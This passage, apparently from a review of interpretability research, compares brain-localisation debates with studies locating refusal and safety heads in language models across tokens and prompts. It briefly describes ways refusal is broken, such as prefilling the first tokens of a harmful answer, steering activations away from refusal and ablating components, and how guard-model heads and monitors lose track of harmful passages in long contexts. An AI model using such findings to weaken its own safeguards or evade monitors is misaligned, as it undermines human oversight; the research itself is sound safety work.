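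Degeneracy also occurs in circuits of a dozen or so neurons, such as the pyloric circuit, which produces a rhythm in the stomachs of crabs and lobsters. In 2004, Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder showed that simulated versions of this circuit can produce nearly the same rhythm with very different synapse strengths and ion channels, the pores that carry a neuron's electrical currents. According to *Brain's Best Kept Secret*, recordings from real animals also show the same rhythm in circuits that differ in structure.

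Because these differences are between individuals, they suggest only that two models trained separately could refuse the same requests by different means. A single reader with two routes is a closer parallel to one model that might use different means on different requests. de Wit and Matheson (2022), in *Context-sensitive computational mechanistic explanation in cognitive neuroscience*, cite evidence of variation both between and within individuals. In one study, native speakers of Chinese and of English did simple arithmetic equally well but with markedly different patterns of brain activity. Another study found several neural substrates for reading braille within individuals.

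### The dispute over functional localisers

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood flow in tens of thousands of small volumes of the brain called voxels. No two brains have the same shape, so to average over people, researchers have to decide which voxels in one brain correspond to which in another. Many use a functional localiser, a short scan that compares two conditions, such as looking at faces and looking at objects, and picks out the voxels that respond more to the first. They then measure the average response of those voxels in the experiment they care about. Researchers find a refusal direction in a language model by much the same procedure, using harmful and harmless prompts instead of faces and objects.

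In 2006 the journal *NeuroImage* published a debate about whether to locate brain regions separately in each person. In *Divide and conquer*, Saxe, Brett and Kanwisher (2006) compared a brain region to the Gulf Stream. The place where the current leaves the American coast can shift by as much as 100 kilometres, so oceanographers find the current before measuring it, instead of sailing to a fixed latitude and longitude. Similarly, the fusiform face area, a region that responds strongly to faces, sits at different coordinates in different people. Its preference for faces was stronger when researchers located it in each person separately than when they used one region drawn from the group average, which included parts of neighbouring regions.

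Saxe and colleagues also argued that a separate localiser prevents "voxel-sniffing", in which researchers search an area for the voxel that best shows the effect they predicted, then present that voxel's response as evidence for the prediction. The search may select a voxel partly because of random noise, which then inflates the result. With a separate localiser, noise in the first scan can't contribute to the second. A localiser also reduces the number of tests from tens of thousands to a handful. At the time, 49% of 1,705 published articles in one database reported only P values uncorrected for the number of tests.

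Researchers can also use a localiser to start an investigation. For example, one brain area responds more to scenes, including furnished rooms, than to faces or single objects. Researchers located it with one set of scans and then showed people furnished rooms, empty rooms, and the furniture without the room. The empty rooms produced as strong a response as the furnished ones, so the area was responding to the layout of the space and not to the number of things in it. Saxe and colleagues insist that a region's name is only a tool and that researchers still have to find out whether the region is a real unit. In their view, some regions are not, such as those in the frontal and parietal lobes that respond during a wide range of tasks.

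The case against came from Karl Friston and four colleagues in *A critique of functional localisers* (2006), and then from Friston and Henson (2006), in *Commentary on*, the reply by Saxe and colleagues. They did not dispute that brains differ. They objected to running the localiser as a separate experiment, because this assumes that a region's preference stays the same when the task changes. In an invented example, a researcher localises a face region while people look at pictures passively and then studies it while they memorise pictures. The numbers are the region's response in arbitrary units:

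| Task | Faces | Objects | Preference for faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive viewing (the localiser) | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Memorising (the main experiment) | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0.2 |

If the main experiment includes only faces, the researcher sees a response of 2.0, the same as before, and reports that the face region is active. Measuring the response to objects, which is 1.8, would have shown that the region hardly distinguishes faces from objects during this task. Friston and Henson recommend a factorial design, which measures every combination of picture and task in one experiment. This gives both the region's average preference for faces (0.6) and how much that preference changes with the task (0.8).

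Saxe and colleagues replied that extra conditions use up scanning time that could go to the comparison of interest. They also cited evidence that localised regions keep their position and preference from one scanning session to the next. This addresses whether the regions are stable over time, but not whether they are stable across tasks if each session uses the same comparison.

Friston and Henson's other objection concerns degeneracy, in which different people use different regions for the same task. Researchers using a localiser would find the right region in each person, but give the different regions the same name and average them. Friston and Henson also noticed that comparing faces with objects picks out several regions, although people outside the field had come to believe that only one region processes faces.

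Researchers still use localisers, which are standard in work on the language areas, although Friston and Henson expected them to disappear. But later evidence has mostly supported their point about context. De Wit and Matheson describe an experiment in which people watched videos and looked for either humans or vehicles. The tuning of almost every region of the cortex shifted towards whatever the person was looking for. A shift in tuning needn't mean a region's function has changed. A face region might still respond most to faces in every task, but a researcher would have to measure that in each one.

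### A language network in people and in models

The language areas are the strongest modern case for localisation. Evelina Fedorenko, Anna Ivanova and Tamar Regev argued in 2024 that they form a "natural kind", a category that exists in the brain whether or not anyone looks for it. *The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2024) summarises the evidence. Researchers locate the areas with a test called a localiser, which compares brain activity when people read sentences with activity when they read lists of made-up words. The regions it picks out are mainly in the left frontal and temporal lobes, and they respond to language far more than to music or arithmetic. People with damage confined to these regions have serious trouble with language, but can largely still calculate, reason and work out what other people are thinking.

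This answers part of Friston and Henson's objection, because researchers have checked the regions' preference across many tasks and lesion evidence agrees. The position is also less rigid than "natural kind" suggests. EvLab's *FAQ*, from Fedorenko's laboratory, acknowledges that researchers may have to split some current regions, merge others and abandon a few.

AlKhamissi and colleagues then ran the same localiser on 18 language models. They gave each model 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 made-up words, and recorded the residual stream after every layer. They counted each entry of the residual stream at each layer as a unit, so a model with 32 layers and 4,096 entries per layer has 131,072 units. They called the 1% of units (about 1,300 in such a model) that most reliably had larger activations for sentences than for made-up words the "language network".

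They ablated these units in ten of the models. Given "The quick brown fox", an intact Mistral-7B continued "jumps over the lazy dog", and it did the same after losing a random 1% of its units. Without its language units, it repeated the word "fool". Ablating language units that made up just 0.125% of all units lowered scores on three sets of language tests, with an average effect of 0.8 standard deviations, compared with 0.1 for random units. The language units also responded more to new sentences than to arithmetic or computer code, as the human language areas do.

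Two other localisers gave less consistent results. One compared hard arithmetic with easy arithmetic to find units for demanding thought in general. The other compared stories about a person's false belief with stories about an outdated photograph to find units for reasoning about minds. AlKhamissi and colleagues ablated the top 1% of units from each localiser in ten models. As expected, ablating the first set did the most damage on the hardest mathematics problems, but only in three models. Ablating the second set did the most damage on questions about false beliefs, as expected, in only four. They used only one benchmark for each ability, so such units may exist in the other models but have gone undetected. Still, a localiser that works for language may not work for something narrower, like refusal.

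The ablations are much better evidence than the localisation. Every model has a top 1% of units, whether or not it contains a network. The language localiser also measured activity at only the last token of each string, so it can't show whether the same units would rank highest at earlier tokens.

A person with aphasia (a language impairment caused by brain damage) can do sums written in digits, but the models could not provide comparable evidence. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that a model without its language units fails at every task, because every task reaches it as text. So these ablations can't separate units that serve language in particular from units that the model needs for everything.

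### Lesioned models and aphasia

Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, varied the kind of damage as well as the amount. They took five models with about one billion parameters each and set 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the weights in one matrix at a time to zero. Each matrix was one of the four in an attention mechanism or one of the three in an MLP block. This gave 2,528 lesions and 112,426 scored replies. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, checked each reply for 21 symptoms that clinicians look for in aphasia. It also checked 6,000 samples of human language, 5,000 of them from people with five types of aphasia.

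Damage to attention and damage to MLP blocks caused symptoms about equally often, with at least one in 56.8% and 59.4% of replies, respectively. MLP damage led more often to vague, formulaic or off-topic text, and attention damage to broken-up words and false starts. This difference was modest but appeared in all five models. Lesions in early layers caused most of the problems with grammar and meaning, while lesions in roughly the last 30% of layers had almost no effect on any symptom.

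That last result is a good example of a silent lesion. Weng and colleagues found that MLP blocks write refusal mostly in the last quarter of the layers. If the same holds in these smaller models, damage that no aphasia test detects could still change what the model agrees to do.

The models' errors mostly did not resemble the patients'. Repetition loops appeared in 43.4% of the models' replies and 10.9% of the human samples, while trouble finding words appeared in 0.3% of the replies and 22.2% of the human samples. In a subset scored by human specialists, 50 of 306 human samples matched a classical aphasia syndrome, and none of the 255 model samples did. Earlier studies had reported that lesioned models reproduce particular types of aphasia. Roll and colleagues could find such resemblances when they looked for them, but the differences were much larger. They always chose the model's most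 probable next token, which encourages loops and explains some of the repetition.

Model size also affected the results. In a model with seven billion parameters, ablating a component in any single layer produced no detectable symptoms, and ablating pairs of components did little more. When Roll and colleagues damaged several layers at once, the symptoms returned. After they removed 25% of the weights from one type of MLP matrix, 41% of replies fell into repetition loops, compared with 2% for one type of attention matrix. Clinicians see a similar pattern in patients who cope with one lesion but not with two. The pattern fits degeneracy and redundancy equally well, and it would also appear if each layer made a small contribution of the same kind. We can't distinguish these explanations by counting symptoms, so we need to look at what the remaining layers do after the damage.

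### Where the comparison with brains breaks down

Saxe and colleagues' best argument for localisers was that the same region sits in different places in different people. This problem doesn't arise within one language model, because head 14.3 is the same head on every prompt. Their argument about scanning time is also weaker for language models, because a researcher can record every activation without noise and run ten thousand prompts overnight. Their warning against voxel-sniffing still applies in full, since a researcher who picks the top heads on 50 prompts and measures their effect on the same 50 will overestimate it.

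Friston and Henson's objection also still holds, and their remedy is much easier to apply to a model than to a person. The refusal studies that read only the last prompt token of short, plain requests have covered one condition. They leave out later tokens, longer conversations and unusual formats. Each of these needs harmless prompts as well as harmful ones, because otherwise a head that responds to everything in that condition will look like a refusal head.

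Brain lesions differ from ablations in a model because a patient's brain goes on changing after an injury. Even in a healthy animal, the neurons that respond during a familiar task can change over weeks (representational drift). When a patient performs normally a year after a stroke, it is hard to know whether a second pathway existed all along or developed during recovery. A model's weights don't change in this way, so if it still refuses after an ablation, whatever produced the refusal was already there. In both brains and models, silencing one part can disturb others that depend on it, but in a model the researcher can see every one of those changes.

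Researchers could not restore H.M.'s hippocampus to see what changed, but they can run a model on the same prompt with and without a head, and can ablate the head at a single token. In the invented refusal, one run could ablate head 14.3 only where the model predicts "breaking", leaving everything stored from earlier positions intact. If the refusal continues as before, the head was not necessary at that token, although another component may have taken over. A second run could ablate the head only at the last prompt token and leave it intact during the reply. This would test whether later words depend on what the head did before the reply began, which Zhou and colleagues' experiment left open.

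## Whether the same heads do the work at every token

Researchers have tracked retrieval heads, which copy information from the prompt into the reply, more closely from token to token than any safety head. Retrieval heads have no special connection with refusal, but it's easy to tell when one is active, because a head that helps copy a word has to attend to that word. They therefore give a good first idea of how much the set of active heads can change within a single reply.

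### Scoring heads one step at a time

Lin and colleagues hid a sentence in a long, irrelevant document and asked five models to find it. The sentence was "The magic word is", followed by a random string of letters and digits, which the models could not have seen in training. At each step of the reply, a head scored 1 if it met both of these conditions, and 0 otherwise:

- The token that receives the most attention from the head lies in the hidden sentence.
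- That token is the same as the one the model is about to produce.

Earlier studies averaged such scores over many documents and kept the top heads as a fixed list. *DySCO* (2026), which builds on that work, describes retrieval heads as a universal set that typically makes up less than 5% of a model's heads. Lin and colleagues kept the scores for each step separate. They used the Jaccard index to compare the heads active at each step with the 20 heads that had the highest average scores, and with the heads active one step earlier.

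| Model | Heads in model | Active per step (mean ± standard deviation) | Active at least once | Overlap with fixed top 20 | Overlap between consecutive steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,024 | 13.0 ± 7.7 | 238 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 672 | 9.7 ± 6.2 | 149 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,152 | 20.2 ± 10.4 | 415 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| Llama-2-13B | 1,600 | 6.2 ± 5.5 | 172 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
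| Phi-4-mini | 768 | 6.1 ± 7.1 | 176 | 0.18 | 0.51 |

The active heads change from one token to the next. If 13 heads are active at each of two consecutive tokens in Llama-3.1-8B, an overlap of 0.28 means that the tokens share five or six of them. That is still far more than chance, since two random sets of 13 heads would usually share none.

Part of the apparent change comes from the scoring. The number of active heads varies widely, and when a step with 5 active heads is followed by one with 21, the score can't exceed 0.24 even if all 5 stay active. Each head is also scored as either 1 or 0. Suppose a head gives 40% of its attention to the right token at one step, then 30% to the right token and 31% to a comma at the next. Its score drops from 1 to 0 even though the head has changed only moderately.

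For comparison, *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) compared lists of heads selected by different criteria. The Jaccard index ranged from 0.075 to 0.564 across the pairs of lists the paper describes. Changing the scoring method can therefore alter a list of heads as much as moving to the next token does.

### A fixed pool of about a hundred heads

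The overlap fell as the fixed list grew, and Lin and colleagues concluded from this that the active heads are "not merely a rotation within a slightly larger fixed pool". Their own figures are evidence for the opposite conclusion, as the earlier calculation for Llama-3.1-8B suggested, and the same reasoning applies to all five models.

The two sets together must include every head on the fixed list, so the Jaccard index can't exceed the number of shared heads divided by the length of that list. Therefore:

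shared heads ≥ Jaccard index × length of the fixed list

Dividing this minimum by the average number of active heads gives the smallest share of active heads that could be on each list, shown in the next table.

| Model | On the top-20 list | On the top-50 list | On the top-100 list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54% | 81% | 95% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 65% | 91% | 99% |
| Qwen3-8B | 46% | 75% | 89% |
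| Llama-2-13B | 67% | 90% | 99% |
| Phi-4-mini | 60% | 89% | 99% |

The active heads change from token to token, but almost all come from a fixed pool of 100. That pool is five times the size of the original list, which is arguably more than "slightly larger". In Llama-3.1-8B, 238 different heads were active at some point, but at least 138 of them were outside the pool, and together these accounted for at most 0.6 of the 13 heads active at an average step.

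The calculation assumes that Lin and colleagues averaged the overlaps and the numbers of active heads over the same steps. There is some reason to doubt this for Llama-2-13B. Its reported entropy, which measures how evenly the activity spreads over the heads, equals that of about 134 heads sharing the work equally, which is too high for a hundred heads to be doing 99% of the work. If steps with no active heads counted towards one average and not the other, the shares in the table would be too high. The pool also comes from one simple task, and another task might use other heads.

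If safety heads behaved in the same way, a developer who protected only the top 20 could miss a third or more of the heads active on a given token. Protecting the top 100 would miss few, but that longer list would be less suitable for a monitor, because on most tokens more than 80 of its heads would be inactive.

### Masking the heads that are active now

A head that attends to the right token might still contribute nothing, so Lin and colleagues also ran an ablation. At each step they ran the model normally, recorded which heads were active and discarded the token. They then masked those heads and reran the step to get the token they kept. For comparison, they masked the same average number of heads, chosen either from the top of the fixed list or at random. In Llama-3.1-8B, masking the active heads destroyed retrieval at nearly every document length and position, while masking the other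 sets did so only in some cases.

They take this to show that fixed retrieval heads can't replace the ones active at a given step. But masking the current heads is a much stronger intervention than masking a fixed list. If the published averages are typical, only about nine of the top 20 heads are active at any step in Llama-3.1-8B, so masking 13 from the top of the list leaves at least four active heads untouched. Masking the current heads also adjusts to how many are active, so it masks all 25 when 25 are active, while the fixed list still masks only 13.

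A head counts as active only if it points at the token the model is about to produce, so the method uses the answer to find the heads pointing to it and then removes them all. The test is also strict, since one wrong character in the random string gives a score of zero. A model that copies each of 20 tokens with 95% reliability would get the whole string right only 36% of the time. A fairer comparison would mask the heads that were active ten tokens earlier in the same reply, which would remove about as many heads from the same pool and change only the timing.

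In another experiment, Lin and colleagues masked some of the active heads and checked whether others took over. They used documents of 5,000 tokens and raised the number of masked heads in steps of five, with 20 runs at each step. Once they had masked at least five heads, between 4.5 and 7 previously inactive heads from the fixed top 20 became active. Accuracy still fell from 100% to zero by the time they had masked 20.

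So the model does respond to the loss, as in the self-repair researchers have found elsewhere, but not enough to make up for it. The figures of 4.5 to 7 are peaks. Lin and colleagues recorded the largest number at any step of each reply because retrieval often collapsed later on under heavy masking, which would have brought the average close to zero. Some of the new heads may also have been copying the wrong thing, since a head scores 1 if it points at whatever token the model produces next, and a damaged model may produce the wrong part of the string. An average step has only 13 active heads, so masking up to 20 usually removes all of them. Losing them all stops the model from copying, but we can't infer from this how well it would copy without a few particular heads.

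In a practical test, fixed heads usually did about as well as changing ones. Lin and colleagues gave models questions that require several facts from a set of documents, and used five heads to choose which passages the model could see. The heads were either the same five throughout or five that a small network predicted would be active at that step. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share of exactly correct answers was 45.6% with the changing heads and 39.8% with the fixed ones. The changing heads were ahead by 0.6 to 1.6 percentage points in three other models, but the fixed heads were ahead by 4.4 points in Llama-3.2-3B. With 10 or 20 heads in Llama-3.1-8B, the gap shrank to one point or less.

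The changes are also fairly predictable. In the string-copying task, a network that used only the model's final hidden state could identify the active heads with an F1 score of 0.80 to 0.86 (F1 combines misses and false alarms into one measure, with a maximum of 1). A monitor could therefore, in principle, identify which heads to read at each token.

### From reading the prompt to writing the reply

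Some changes in which heads do the work may happen at particular points, and the switch from reading the prompt to writing the reply is an obvious candidate. *PeekKV* (Go and Park, 2026) aims to save memory by discarding stored keys and values that a model won't need, which requires predicting from an early measurement which heads will matter later.

They measured a head's activity by its strongest attention to any one position in the prompt, excluding the first few tokens and the most recent ones. This measure varies by degree, so it avoids the all-or-nothing problem. They ranked the heads by total activity over the whole reply, then tested how well the heads' activity at a single token predicts that ranking, using a rank correlation where 1 is a perfect match.

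At the last prompt token, the average correlation was 0.58. At the next token, the first of the reply, it was 0.77. On the coding benchmark, however, the correlation at the first reply token was only 0.41, because replies opened with about five formatting tokens, such as the marks that begin a block of code. When Go and Park skipped these and used the first token with real content, the correlation rose to 0.77.

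They conclude that the active heads change between reading and writing, and at formatting tokens, but stay stable across content tokens. Their memory results support this to some extent. On a set of long-document tasks, they limited Llama-3.1-8B to 3% of its stored keys and values, and chose which to keep using measurements at different tokens. Accuracy was 81% when they measured at one content token, 66% at the last 32 prompt tokens, and 61% at the first reply token, whatever it happened to be.

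But even with a correlation of 0.77 with an average over the reply, the ranking of heads can still change a lot from one token to the next, especially among the top dozen. Formatting tokens can't explain what Lin and colleagues saw, since the replies in their study were mostly a random string with a few hyphens. The two studies are compatible if the broad ranking of heads is stable while the top few keep changing.

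The 0.58 figure may be a problem for research on refusal, because researchers have mostly looked for safety heads at the last prompt token. In a chat model, this is usually a formatting token, part of the marker that opens the model's turn. It's a sensible place to look for what determines the first word of the reply, but if safety heads followed the pattern Go and Park found, it would be a poor place to learn which heads are active during the rest of the reply. This is only a guess, since their tasks involved documents, code and software tools, and no refusals.

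### Heads that stay the same

Some heads' attention hardly depends on the input. Li, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, trained language models normally for half of the training run, then picked out the heads whose attention varied least from text to text. They replaced these heads' attention weights with fixed averages, so that each head always attended to the same positions in the same proportions, and continued training. With a quarter of the heads fixed, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by 0.77% in a model with 124 million parameters and by 0.51% in one with a billion. Choosing the heads at random nearly doubled the increase in the smaller model.

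So perhaps a quarter of the heads in such a model could do the same routing for every token and every text. Their output would still vary with the text, because Li and colleagues fixed only the positions a head attends to, not the content at those positions. The rest of the model also had half of its training left to adjust to the fixed heads. These heads are unlikely to be the ones safety researchers care about, because they are mostly in the early layers and spread their attention widely, while a retrieval head attends to a single token.

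In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) measured how much attention each head pays on average from one word to another over a large body of text, and how far it departs from that average in a particular context. Early in training, they could replace every head with its average without making the model's predictions worse. The replacement began to worsen predictions around the time models learn to copy patterns from earlier in the text, and the effect kept growing as training continued.

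Adler and colleagues ranked heads by how far each head departs from its average, and heads already known for using information from the context came near the top. Retrieval heads also use information from the context, so they are probably among the most changeable heads in a model. Turnover among heads with other functions may therefore be lower than Lin and colleagues' figures suggest.

The best evidence for stable safety heads comes from guard models, separate language models that label text as safe or unsafe. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) placed harmful passages in harmless Wikipedia text and increased the total length from about 250 words to 32,000. Across 15 guard models and settings, the share of harmful passages caught fell by 50 percentage points on average, and for one model it fell from 86% to 0.1%. When they filled the space with copies of the harmful passage instead,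 the share fell by only 18 points on average, so length alone was not the main problem.

In six of the guard models, Chen and colleagues examined which heads attend to the harmful passage from the token where the model gives its verdict. The top 5% of heads supplied between 28% and 52% of all the attention the passage received. They then ranked the heads at each of eight text lengths by how strongly each head favoured the passage over the surrounding text, and picked the 5% with the best average rank. These heads favoured the harmful passage at 250 words and at 32,000. However, the models' total attention to the passage fell to between a third and a fifth of its earlier level, as more of it went to the extra text.

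These heads persist partly because Chen and colleagues selected heads that ranked high at every length. Firmer support comes from an intervention in which they multiplied the attention from these heads to the harmful passage by eight. Detection rose by 6.4 points on average, while the same change to random heads slightly reduced it. The heads in each guard model also largely matched those in the general model it was built from, so safety training seems to have strengthened existing heads rather than created new ones.

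In this case, a fixed list of safety heads would still be correct at 32,000 words, but the guard model would miss the harmful passage. The heads keep their role but lose much of their influence over the verdict. The study covers only the token before the verdict, so it is evidence for stability across contexts but not across tokens.

### Where refusal happens in a prompt and a reply

Studies of refusal have tracked its signal across many token positions, but usually without examining which heads produce it. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (2026) used interventions on Qwen2.5-7B to find which positions matter, and found that the signal starts before the last prompt token, at the harmful word itself (such as "hack"), and builds over the tokens just after it. A list of heads identified at the last prompt token may therefore omit heads that contributed earlier.

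*Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the components behind refusal can also work partway through a reply. If an attacker writes the first 25 tokens of a harmful answer and lets the model continue, refusal rates on AdvBench fall from nearly 100% to below 10%. But when Zhang and colleagues inserted the marker that opens the model's turn into the middle of the harmful answer, well-aligned models usually stopped and refused. Classifiers that read the activations at the inserted marker told harmful conversations from harmless ones with over 99.5% accuracy, and those that read the latest word of the answer did consistently worse.

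The kind of token seems to matter here, rather than how far into the reply it comes. In training, models mostly learn to refuse right after that marker, so the same components may respond whenever it appears. In the invented example, head 14.3 becomes inactive after the first words of the reply, and inserting the marker a hundred tokens later might reactivate it. Zhang and colleagues did not look at individual heads, so this remains a prediction.

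### Refusal in reasoning models

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought before it answers, so a refusal could become fixed at any point in the chain. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) tested four open models on 1,946 harmful or borderline requests. They generated five chains of thought for each request and five answers for each chain. Answers that followed the same chain agreed with one another far more than answers to the same request in general. So whether a model would refuse often wasn't fixed before it began to reason.

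To find where in the chain of thought the outcome was determined, Yamaguchi and colleagues cut chains after each sentence and let the model continue ten times from every cut. They used 32 requests per model, chosen because the outcome depended heavily on the chain. In a small Llama model trained on the reasoning of the much larger DeepSeek-R1, the first sentence often determined whether the model refused or complied. It refused every time the chain opened with the thought that "someone is asking me how to commit identity theft", but nearly always complied when the chain opened by "trying to figure out how someone might commit identity theft". In GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI trained to reason about its safety policies, the outcome was determined more gradually.

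Once the model has written down a verdict, later heads can use it. *Beyond a Single Direction* (Yang, Meier and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the text contributes to refusal in the same small Llama model by pushing the model's activations away from refusal. The model stopped refusing in 39% of cases with its original chain of thought held in place, 70% with the chain removed, and 94% when it wrote a new chain under the same push. The new chain preserved about half of the effect after the push ended. The heads that detect harm in the request may therefore matter less by the time the answer starts, because the model's own words now contain the information.

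In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to predict refusal from the last layer's activations at the end of a text, then applied it at every token. In models with poor safety training, the predicted chance of refusal rose during the reasoning and stayed high. It then dropped abruptly at the fixed marker that closes the reasoning, in the last few tokens before the answer. In better-aligned models it dropped little or not at all, and in some it rose.

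To find heads that could be responsible for the drop, Yin and colleagues fed each head's output at that position into the probe by itself. A small number of heads pushed strongly against refusal. When they removed the 3% that did so most strongly, the rate of harmful answers fell below 10%. Without intervention, the two main models they tried to repair gave harmful answers to between 19% and 38% of the requests, depending on the test.

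This is the closest that work on reasoning models has come to tying particular heads to a particular moment. But Yin and colleagues scored the heads at one position, while the formula for their ablation scales down a head's output at every position. The result would therefore look the same whether the heads suppress refusal only at the closing marker or throughout the reasoning. Yin and colleagues also warn that other components may compensate for the missing heads, and that removing many heads can make the model's text incoherent.

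Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *First Token Matters*, place the failure at the start of the reasoning rather than the end. They compared three reasoning models with ordinary chat models from the same families. In each chat model, they located safety heads once and used the heads' outputs to define a set of refusal directions. They then measured how far both models' activations extended along those directions at each token. This signal was fairly similar in the two models while they read a harmful prompt, but at the first output token it stayed strong in the chat model and fell sharply in the reasoning model. Relative to the signal's average strength, the gap widened by 189% in the Llama pair, 100% in the larger Qwen pair and only 20% in the smaller one.

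Some difference at this token is expected, because the chat model is starting a refusal while the reasoning model is starting its reasoning. The reasoning models nearly always began with a word like "Okay", even when they went on to refuse. But an intervention suggests that the position matters. When Yang, Yu and colleagues added the refusal direction at the first output token, harmful answers fell from 37% to 7% in the Llama reasoning model and from 49% to 15% in the smaller Qwen one. Forcing the reasoning to begin with a safety-related word also helped, though that changes the text as well as the activations.

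The two accounts don't have to conflict, even though they cover some of the same models. The signal could fall at the first token, recover as the model thinks about the request, and fall again at the end. Yin and colleagues' curves do rise gradually at first. But one group used a probe on the last layer and the other averaged over all layers, so their curves can't simply be joined.

Weng and colleagues compared attention and MLP outputs at six positions in the output of reasoning models. Harmfulness was easiest to read near the start of the reasoning and again just before the answer. Inside the reasoning, it was easier to read from the attention outputs than from the MLP outputs, but at the boundaries the two were about equal. Attention showed no equivalent of the late jump in refusal support from the MLP blocks described earlier. The roles of attention and MLPs therefore depend on the position,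 so any list of safety components that covers both should also vary by position.

Switching reasoning on or off can also change what a head attends to. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) examined attention at the first generated token to find heads that support refusal. With reasoning off, the model attended to the empty space where the reasoning would have been, and with reasoning on, it attended to the marker for the model's turn. *ACTR* (2026) similarly compared two modes to find neurons that help a model use its reasoning safely. It ranked neurons in each mode and subtracted one list from the other. The subtraction would leave no neurons if both modes relied on the same ones.

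### What nobody has measured

Lin and colleagues scored each retrieval head again at every token and counted how many stayed active, but no published study appears to have done this for safety heads. Yin and colleagues scored heads at one position. Yang, Yu and colleagues chose their heads once, in a different model, and then followed a direction. Weng and colleagues compared whole blocks at six positions. The published evidence fits two possibilities: the safety heads in a given model might be the same few from the first word of a refusal to the last, or they might rotate within a pool of a hundred.

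One obstacle is that refusal has no equivalent of the copied token. When the model in the invented example reaches the word "locksmiths", that word is not obviously a refusal or a non-refusal. Chu and colleagues' method comes close to a solution by averaging each head's output over the tokens of a reply and projecting the result onto a refusal direction. Without the averaging, it would give a score for every head at every token. A large projection doesn't prove that a head matters, so researchers would then have to ablate the highest-scoring heads at single tokens and check whether the rest of the reply is still a refusal.

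They would also need to run the same analysis on harmless replies of similar length and count formatting tokens separately. The heads that matter change from token to token whatever the model is writing, and without these checks researchers could easily mistake that change for something specific to refusal.

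## Whether one circuit serves every prompt of a task

Researchers can also keep the token position fixed and change the prompt. This is easiest with simple tasks such as addition, because each prompt has one correct answer and a template can generate thousands of prompts. The usual method averages scores over the prompts and returns a single circuit for the task. Several groups have checked whether the model uses that circuit on each prompt.

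### Consistency and specificity

Li and Subramani tested five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families on six tasks. These were two-digit addition, evaluating Boolean expressions such as "true and not false", working out who receives an object in a sentence, multiple-choice questions about colours, and an easy and a hard set of school science questions. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they scored every component and kept the top 10% as that prompt's circuit, ignoring the connections. The task circuit consisted of the components that appeared in at least half of the prompts' circuits. They measured consistency as

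reuse = average over prompts of (components in both the prompt's circuit and the task circuit ÷ components in the prompt's circuit)

Suppose three prompts have the circuits {a, b, c, d}, {a, b, c, e} and {a, b, f, g}. The task circuit is {a, b, c}, which covers three quarters of the first two circuits and half of the third, so reuse is 67%.

Specificity is a matter of damage. Ablating a task's own circuit should hurt that task more than ablating some other task's circuit does:

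specificity gap = accuracy lost on task A by ablating A's circuit − average accuracy lost on A by ablating another task's circuit

If ablating the addition circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 60 points, and ablating the other five circuits lowers it by 58 points on average, the gap is 2 points.

They scored components with two methods, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) and relevance patching (RelP), and repeated everything with individual neurons instead of heads and MLP blocks.

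| Unit | Scoring method | Median reuse | Average specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

The circuits of heads and MLP blocks recur from prompt to prompt but are not very specific to the task. The neuron circuits are specific to their tasks, but most of the neurons in any one prompt's circuit are not in the task circuit. Mean ablation gave much the same results as zero ablation.

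### Why the size of the unit matters

A large unit is likely to recur simply because it does many things. Each prompt's circuit in Gemma 2 2B has about 24 of the model's 234 heads and MLP blocks. On average, 20 or more of those 24 were MLP blocks, and the model has only 26. Any two sets of 22 blocks chosen from 26 share at least 18, so these circuits would overlap heavily whatever the tasks were. In the Gemma 2 models, the circuits for Boolean expressions and for choosing the recipient were identical. A random control also can't include as many MLP blocks as such a circuit, because only a few are left outside the circuit to draw from.

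The circuits in Llama-3.2-3B contained more heads, but all 28 of its MLP blocks were in the top 10% on almost every addition prompt. Of the 17 components that all six task circuits shared in this model, 14 were MLP blocks. One of the three heads, 15.18, directed much of its attention to the digits in addition problems and to the names in sentences about people. It may have a general function, such as finding the important words. Most refusal studies rank heads, but the reuse figures combine heads with MLP blocks, so they don't show how consistent the heads alone are.

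Neurons have the opposite problem. Each MLP block in Llama-3.2-3B contains 8,192 of them, and even when the model solves two prompts in the same way, it can use different neurons in the same block, for example because one prompt is about Anna and the other is about Tom.

Li and Subramani found good evidence of this when they repeated the study in Gemma 2 2B using features, the directions that a sparse autoencoder (a separately trained network) extracts from the model's activations. On the recipient task, they ablated the 256 features shared by at least half the prompts, and accuracy stayed at 100%. Ablating each prompt's own top 10% of features instead reduced the probability of the correct name by a factor of more than 100,000. They conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from prompt to prompt. Low reuse among small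 units may therefore reflect a change in content rather than method.

The shared neurons are important even though reuse is low. Ablating them removed about half of the models' accuracy on average, beyond what ablating random neurons removed. A set of components can be necessary on most prompts even if it is a small part of what the model uses on each. This may help explain how Yu and colleagues could break refusal on a new benchmark with one fixed set of components, most of them neurons.

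### When two scoring methods disagree

EAP-IG, the gradient method described earlier, averages the gradient over steps between two inputs. RelP replaces that gradient with a signal passed back through the layers under modified rules, such as treating each head's attention weights as constants.

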